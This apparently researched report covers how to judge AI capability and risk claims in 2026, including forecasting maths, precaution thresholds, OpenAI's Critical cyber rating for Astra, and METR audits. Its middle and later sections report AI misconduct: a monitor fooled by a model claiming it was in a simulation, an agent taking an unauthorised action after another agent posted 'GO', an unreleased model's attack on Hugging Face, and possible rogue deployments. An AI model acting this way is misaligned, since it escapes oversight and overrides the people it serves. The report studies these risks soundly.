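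The amount of guidance the agents received matters more for judging their capability than who found the enzyme system first. Agents that find such a system after an expert tells them where to look are useful assistants, but choosing where to look is a much rarer skill. In early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do, so it was too soon to say how important the finding was. If the claim is overstated, the first harm is that the Copenhagen researchers lose credit, and other scientists may hesitate to show a chatbot unpublished work.

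### Closed websites and a falling Bitcoin

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches…* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

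Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but no mass exploitation. This doesn't make the closures an overreaction, because the flaws were real, attackers were trying to use them, and limiting access for a short time is easy to reverse. The precautions may also partly explain why little happened. The best check would be to look at sites that stayed open without the fixes. If thousands of them were unharmed, people had overestimated how fast attackers would move.

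The other alarm began on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms and described no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency also saw no immediate threat, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat…* (2026). Bitcoin's price fell sharply after news of the findings, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048…* (2026).

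The fall in Bitcoin's price may have been reasonable, even though it looks like panic. An assurance of "no immediate threat" is little comfort to someone who plans to hold Bitcoin for ten years. The reassuring news about RSA-2048, a standard that banks use, doesn't settle the matter either, because Bitcoin relies on a different kind of signature. If investors believe there is a 10% chance that their coins will become worthless, a 10% fall in the price is reasonable. Whether the market overreacted depends on details that the companies are withholding.

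They have a good reason to withhold the details, which could help attackers. They did say that the newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. More statements like that would reassure owners of safe systems, but each would also narrow down which systems are weak.

### Secrecy and commercial motives

Secrecy about the Hugging Face attack was less justified once the flaws were fixed. Wijk and his two colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that, apart from the redactions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations to examine, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

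Without such an inquiry, officials have to work from partial accounts. OpenAI kept the experimental model internal, but *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released" it. The announcement came from the Attorney General of Pennsylvania, one of 15 states seeking answers. The difference matters because a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered these tests.

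Companies also have reasons both to overstate and to understate a model's capability. A powerful model attracts customers and investors, but a "Critical" rating can stop its development. A reader could therefore suspect OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2 in 2019 and of playing down its models in July 2026, but a motive doesn't prove that it did either. OpenAI's warning about Astra delayed a model it wanted to sell, and claims that go against a company's interest deserve more trust than claims that serve it. But a "Critical" rating can also serve the company by advertising the model's power.

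### Trusting a system too much

Overestimating a system can hurt the people who rely on it. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states have sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* that Florida accuses the company of marketing the chatbot aggressively while concealing serious risks. These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving the model.

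A chatbot can be right nearly all the time and still be a poor adviser for someone in a crisis. Before it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that, without any outside filter, about 0.02% of the model's replies would break OpenAI's rules on mental health, or about 200,000 in every billion. Many of those replies would do no harm, but a person in distress can't tell which ones are bad, and the model's good answers on other subjects make the bad ones easier to believe.

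People also check a system less carefully when they trust it. Suppose a system gives bad advice in 10% of cases and staff catch nine mistakes out of ten, so bad advice gets through in 1% of cases. A better system gives bad advice in 3% of cases, but staff have come to rely on it and catch one mistake in five. Bad advice now gets through in 2.4% of cases, so the better system does more than twice as much harm.

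AI systems that check other AI systems can fail in the same way. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. At OpenAI, one agent hesitated over an unauthorised action, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

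### Alarms that wear out attention

More monitoring means more false alarms. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, and the company found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The incidents came from seven runs, fewer than one per million flagged transcripts. No human team could have read all the flagged transcripts, and anyone who tried would soon have expected the next one to be harmless.

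OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but it will work only if false alarms are rare. If one alert in a hundred is real, a tired engineer who dismisses them all will be right 99% of the time. The late-May warning at OpenAI had no effect even without that kind of fatigue.

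Public warnings face a similar problem. A website manager who closed a site over the PHP flaws and saw no attack may struggle to get permission to close it next time, even if closing it was the right decision.

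## Reaching a calibrated judgement and deciding what to do

OpenAI had incomplete evidence when it restarted its tests in July 2026, as did the people who closed their websites in October. An assessor can help with such decisions by estimating separately how probable a claim about a system is and how probable it would have to be to justify a particular response. People who confuse the two call a danger likely because it would be terrible, or unlikely because dealing with it would be expensive.

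### A claim that can turn out to be false

Nobody can refute the bare claim that a system is superintelligent, because its defenders can always change what the word means. Google DeepMind's standard is much more precise, but testing it would require a contest against tens of thousands of experts, which nobody can run. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) doubt that we would necessarily know whether someone had built AGI, even after the fact. An assessor therefore has to replace the word "superintelligent" with observable events.

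A usable claim specifies the tasks, the budget, the deadline and the judge. For example, someone might predict that by 31 December 2027 one AI system, working without human help and with at most $1 million of computing per question, will settle 15 of 20 open questions that panels in ten fields chose in advance. Failure would clearly count against the claim, though success would still leave some doubt about other kinds of work.

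Forecasters can misunderstand even a carefully worded question. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, whether AI progress would become three times as fast. To make "progress" measurable, it defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year over those six years, the same growth in two years would be a millionfold increase. Some participants still seem to have understood the question differently.

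### Three explanations for a strong result

A system that does something impressive could be a narrow tool with a lot of compute, a broad agent at the level of a human expert, or a superintelligence. Before seeing the results, the assessor should write down what each would do.

| Observation | Narrow tool with much compute | Broad expert-level agent | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt allowed instead of a thousand | Success rate collapses | Does about as well as a professional's first attempt | Usually succeeds |
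| Unfamiliar office work with no automatic checker | Needs people to break it into pieces | Meets the standard for an employee | Clearly better than the best staff |
| Questions that a field has failed to answer for ten years | Settles a few, where a computer can check the attempts | Settles one occasionally | Settles them regularly, in many fields |
| Forecasts of events outside its speciality | Poor | Level with professionals | Ahead over a large number of questions |

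The first row separates the narrow tool from the other two but does little to separate an expert from a superintelligence. The third row separates those two better, provided the questions come from many fields. A single famous proof fits all three columns to some extent.

### Combining two findings

Bayes' rule tells the assessor how far a finding should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds:

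odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an assessor starts with a 5% probability that a new system is a superintelligence, which means odds of 1 to 19. The system then completes a month-long research project without help, which has a ratio of 4, and solves most of a set of new physics calculations, which has a ratio of 3. If the findings are independent, the assessor multiplies the odds by both ratios and gets 12 to 19, which is a probability of 12/31, or 39%.

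These findings overlap, however. The table gives the invented assumptions behind the two ratios:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of completing the project | Chance of solving the calculations | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool | 76% | 10% | 15% | 8% |
| Expert-level agent | 19% | 60% | 90% | 68% |
| Superintelligence | 5% | 80% | 90% | 24% |

On their own, the calculations favour superintelligence by 3 to 1, because most of the alternatives are narrow tools that would fail at them. But the research project has already made a narrow tool much less likely. The main alternative is now an expert-level agent, which would solve the calculations just as often as a superintelligence, so the calculations multiply the odds by only 1.5. Together, the two findings multiply the odds by 6 instead of 12, which gives odds of 6 to 19, or a probability of 24%. The probability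 of an expert-level agent rose more, from 19% to 68%.

Benchmark results overlap because a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. Epoch's index relies on this pattern to predict a model's scores on many tests from a single number. Tests can also share an error. If a model has learned to exploit scoring programs, all its software scores may be too high.

Treating overlapping tests as independent can produce far too much confidence. Ten mathematics benchmarks, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would together multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise a 5% probability to 98%. An assessor can avoid this by asking how surprising each new score is to someone who already knows the others. After nine good mathematics scores, a tenth is hardly surprising under any of the three explanations, so a test on real office work would be more useful.

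### When a failure outweighs two successes

Suppose the same system then tries a range of office jobs and meets the employee standard in none of them. The assessor expects this result from 95% of narrow tools, 20% of expert-level agents and 2% of superintelligences. The probability of superintelligence falls from 24% to about 2%, which is lower than it was before the two successes.

A failure lowers the probability that a system is superintelligent by more when the testers have elicited its abilities well. If poor software or unclear instructions would make even a superintelligence fail in this way one time in ten, the probability falls only to 10%.

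A result that everyone already expected has little effect on a forecast. In METR's survey, both experts and superforecasters thought that beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, would not be very informative, since many expected AI systems to do so by 2027 anyway. Success at open-ended projects lasting a month raised the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration from 8% to 18%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts moved only from 20% to 20.5%. With so few participants these numbers are only suggestive, but they support spending money on long, open-ended tests.

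### A range, a date and a score

The figure of 24% depends on guesses. If reasonable people could start anywhere from 2% to 10% and put the joint ratio anywhere from 4 to 9, the result ranges from about 8% to 50%. An assessor should publish that range with the central estimate and explain which assumption matters most. The assessor should also date the judgement, because a new model or better software can make it obsolete within weeks.

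Once the outcome is known, the Brier score measures how good the forecast was:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 24% scores 0.06 if the claim is false and 0.58 if it is true, while a forecast of 39% scores 0.15 or 0.37. If a forecaster believes the chance is 24% and is right, reporting 24% scores 0.182 on average and reporting 39% scores 0.205. Forecasters use this rule because exaggerating or playing down a belief makes the expected score worse.

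One bad score doesn't prove that a forecaster was careless. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Dan Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025, which gave the forecast a Brier score of 0.95. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in 43 times. A string of such surprises, all towards faster progress, would show that the forecasts were too low.

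The Brier score works less well for very rare events. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance scores almost exactly 1. These scores barely differ, although the 1% forecast might have justified precautions that the other did not.

### How probable must a danger be?

A probability doesn't settle what to do. Let C be the cost of taking a precaution that turns out to be needless, and L the cost of lacking one that was needed. Precaution has the lower expected cost when:

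(1 − p) × C < p × L, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

If a needless precaution does 1 unit of harm and omitting a needed one does 20, the precaution is worth taking when the probability that the system is dangerous is above 1/21, or about 5%. At 24%, the expected harm is 0.76 units from acting and 4.8 from waiting. An assessor can therefore recommend the precaution while still thinking that the system is probably not dangerous. Even the bottom of the range, 8%, is above this threshold, so more argument about the exact probability would not change the decision.

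Estimates of how bad each mistake would be are usually guesses too. If lacking a needed precaution is only 5 times as bad as taking a needless one, the threshold rises to 17%, and if it is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. It helps to start from the probability and work out what ratio would justify the precaution. At 24%, the precaution is worth taking if the ratio is more than about 3.2, so people who disagree about whether it is 10 or 50 can still agree to take it.

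The rule gives bad advice when the probabilities are extremely small. Someone could claim that lacking a precaution would be a billion times worse than taking it, so a one-in-a-billion chance of needing it would justify taking it. Nobody can estimate such a chance, because an error in the reasoning is far more likely than the event. Someone else could claim, on equally thin evidence, that the precaution would cause the disaster. An assessor should ask for some evidence that the danger is real before multiplying by an enormous harm. A 1% chance of a serious attack is large enough for the rule to apply, since people routinely insure against less likely losses.

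Precautions can also do harm. Limits on American models kept Hugging Face from using them while it was under attack. A needless restriction that left hospitals without a tool they use to defend their networks might do a harm of 8 instead of 1. The threshold then rises to 8/28, or 29%, and a 24% probability no longer justifies the restriction. If the harm is still 1 but the precaution works only half the time, it prevents an average loss of 10 instead of 20, so the threshold is 1/11, or 9%.

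### Graded responses

A company rarely has to choose between doing nothing and stopping all its work. It can start with cheap steps and save the expensive ones for stronger evidence. In this invented example, the third column gives the additional loss that each step prevents:

| Response | Cost if needless | Loss prevented if needed | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tests and closer monitoring | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
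| Limits on who can use the dangerous abilities | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| A pause in training stronger models | 10 | 30 | 25% |

The company would pause if it treated the physics calculations and the research project as independent, because a probability of 39% supports all three steps, but not if it allowed for their overlap, because 24% supports only the first two. Since 24% is so close to the threshold for pausing, it would be sensible to run another test next, preferably one that can distinguish an expert-level agent from a superintelligence.

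Governments can prepare in a similar way. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* argues that some preparation is worthwhile even though it is very uncertain how far automated AI research would accelerate progress. One reason it gives is that a modest early response reduces the risk that a political backlash later leads to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

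### How OpenAI turned capability into a threshold

Developers seldom publish probabilities. Their safety frameworks define levels of capability and attach stronger safeguards to the higher ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has a High and a Critical level for cyber capability. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
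- It can plan and carry out a new kind of complete attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI has often acted before it was sure that a model had reached a level. In December 2025, the company said it was planning as though each new model could reach High (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). GPT-5 had scored 27% on a hacking exercise that August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. With scores rising that fast, OpenAI would have been unwise to wait for proof before preparing. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High.

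The statement about Astra came on 7 August, after a few days of internal tests. OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability. The company paused the work that fell short of its stricter rules, extended automatic monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent, and planned tests by government agencies and outside safety groups.

By 1 September OpenAI had positive evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the answers might have been in the training data, the company made a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when someone opened a web page in a well-protected browser. It also combined several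 flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI now judged that Astra met the Critical threshold. The threshold's first condition requires "many" systems, but OpenAI's examples come from one browser and one operating system, so the judgement still involved some extrapolation. AISI's later tests on a hardened network gave that judgement more support.

### Showing danger and failing to rule it out

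One verified success shows that a model can carry out an attack, but failed attempts only put an upper limit on its likely success rate. If a model fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. To bring that limit down to 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. Even a 1% success rate matters if an attacker can make hundreds of attempts.

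"We cannot rule it out" can therefore mean that testers found alarming signs, or that they have hardly begun to test. In its August statement, OpenAI mentioned strong results but gave no probability, so readers could not tell whether it meant 5% or 60%. Companies could help by stating how low the probability of a danger must be before they consider it ruled out. If missing a real danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold would be about 5%.

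Danger also depends on safeguards and on what the model tends to do. METR could therefore judge, without contradiction, that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk and that they might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI therefore needs the other safeguards it describes, such as programs that monitor for misuse across several conversations.

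The precautions had measurable drawbacks. The training pause after the Hugging Face attack lasted two weeks, and monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also warned customers that Astra's safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. A company can use figures like these to replace at least one of the guesses in the decision rule.

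### What outside assessors need to see

An assessor who receives only a table of scores can't tell whether a model cheated, refused to answer or ran out of tokens. They need access to the strongest internal model with its safeguards off, the full record of each attempt and the budget it was given. To judge risk as well as ability, they need to know what the model can access inside the company and how staff monitor it.

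METR got much of this in early 2026 from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies each gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not yet make one that would be very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

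The companies had no right to approve the final report, but any of them could have withdrawn quietly before agreeing to share its information. If companies with bad results are more likely to withdraw, the ones that remain will make the industry look safer than it is. METR did not always mention redactions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It says its need for good relations with the companies influenced some of these choices. An assessor with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to hold back.

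In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says it prefers regular assessments of a whole company to a single test at a model's release. The Hugging Face attack supports this approach, since an unreleased model carried out most of it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that assessors examine whether training hides signs of worse behaviour, whether agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

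Auditors will need more than access to judge risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before there is much to audit. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could check, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a test of good behaviour only because it learned to pass such tests in training. Companies could begin by publishing claims specific enough that an auditor could find them false.

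### Why informed people still disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what effects AI capability will have. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but which they still count as "normal" technologies. They argue that a new ability has to become a product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws then have to change. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor think better AI would not remove such obstacles, so they don't expect even self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence. Narayanan was still making this case in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

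They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about this theory. The Riemann proof therefore does little to test it, and a year without such results would also do little. But they also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections, and this prediction could turn out to be false. The tie between bots and professionals on Metaculus in the summer of 2026 is consistent with it. If the bots keep gaining at the same rate, the prediction could soon look wrong.

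Dan Williams doubts that AI will soon automate its own development, far surpass people at almost everything and transform the world shortly afterwards, partly because he starts from a low prior: changes of this size and speed rarely happen. But he finds no decisive argument against the forecasts, and thinks the best objections are to the speed and scale of change rather than its direction. That seems a reasonable reading of the record. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario for the years to 2026 whose technical predictions held up well. Narayanan and Kapoor call those predictions "eerily accurate" but say the scenario was mostly wrong about society, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

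Others disagree about whether AI research can produce AI that speeds up further AI research. On 13 November 2026, Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research is similar to mathematics, but that trying thousands of combinations would work even better in AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories, which AI has rarely supplied, while AI companies mostly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why.

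Critics reply that choosing the right measure of progress is most of the work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests several measures, including how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters a new video game, and whether a system trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These are hard to cheat on, but a laboratory still has to find out which experiments would improve its results. Patel also concedes that current systems are worse than people at almost everything and could not do his video editor's job.

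Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced that better AI could keep accelerating research on a fixed supply of computers. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The gap is smaller than it sounds, because one finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move someone from 20% to 50%.

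Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A government that planned around that date alone would ignore a one-in-five chance of a much earlier upheaval. More generally, Genewein and colleagues argue that when growth may be exponential or faster, the average or median forecast may be of little use for decisions.

Erdil and Kokotajlo both give probabilities far above 5%, and both think society needs a serious plan. They disagree more about expensive measures, and Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development. He calls on the laboratories to pause work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

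### What each would expect to see next

The last column contains inferences from each position, except for the test that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed themselves.

| View | What it expects | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | A world in 2027 much like that of 2025, with gradual effects even if capability grows quickly | AI forecasters clearly ahead of trained teams for several seasons, or rapid change in heavily regulated industries |
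| Dan Williams | Progress in the predicted direction, but slower and less even | Systems far above people at nearly everything within a few years |
| Erdil | In 2027, AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed | Years of progress within months, without more computers |
| Patel | AI equal to the best AI researchers within a couple of years, then as much progress in one year as from GPT-3 to GPT-6 | No such AI researcher by the end of 2028 |

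Some of these results would attract attention but settle little. Erdil expects AI to beat any video game in 2027, and anyone who expects superintelligence that year would too, so success would barely help show which view is right. The speed of research on a fixed amount of compute would be far more informative, but only the companies have the data.

At the start of 2029, people can score the forecasts about an intelligence explosion. Erdil's 20% will get a Brier score of 0.04 if none has happened and 0.64 if one has, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% will get 0.25 either way. Scores on many smaller questions before then would be a better guide to whose judgement to trust.

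People may still disagree about AI's effects even when they have better evidence about its capability. The participants in METR's survey also estimated the chance of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when METR asked them to assume that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast, but the gap remained.
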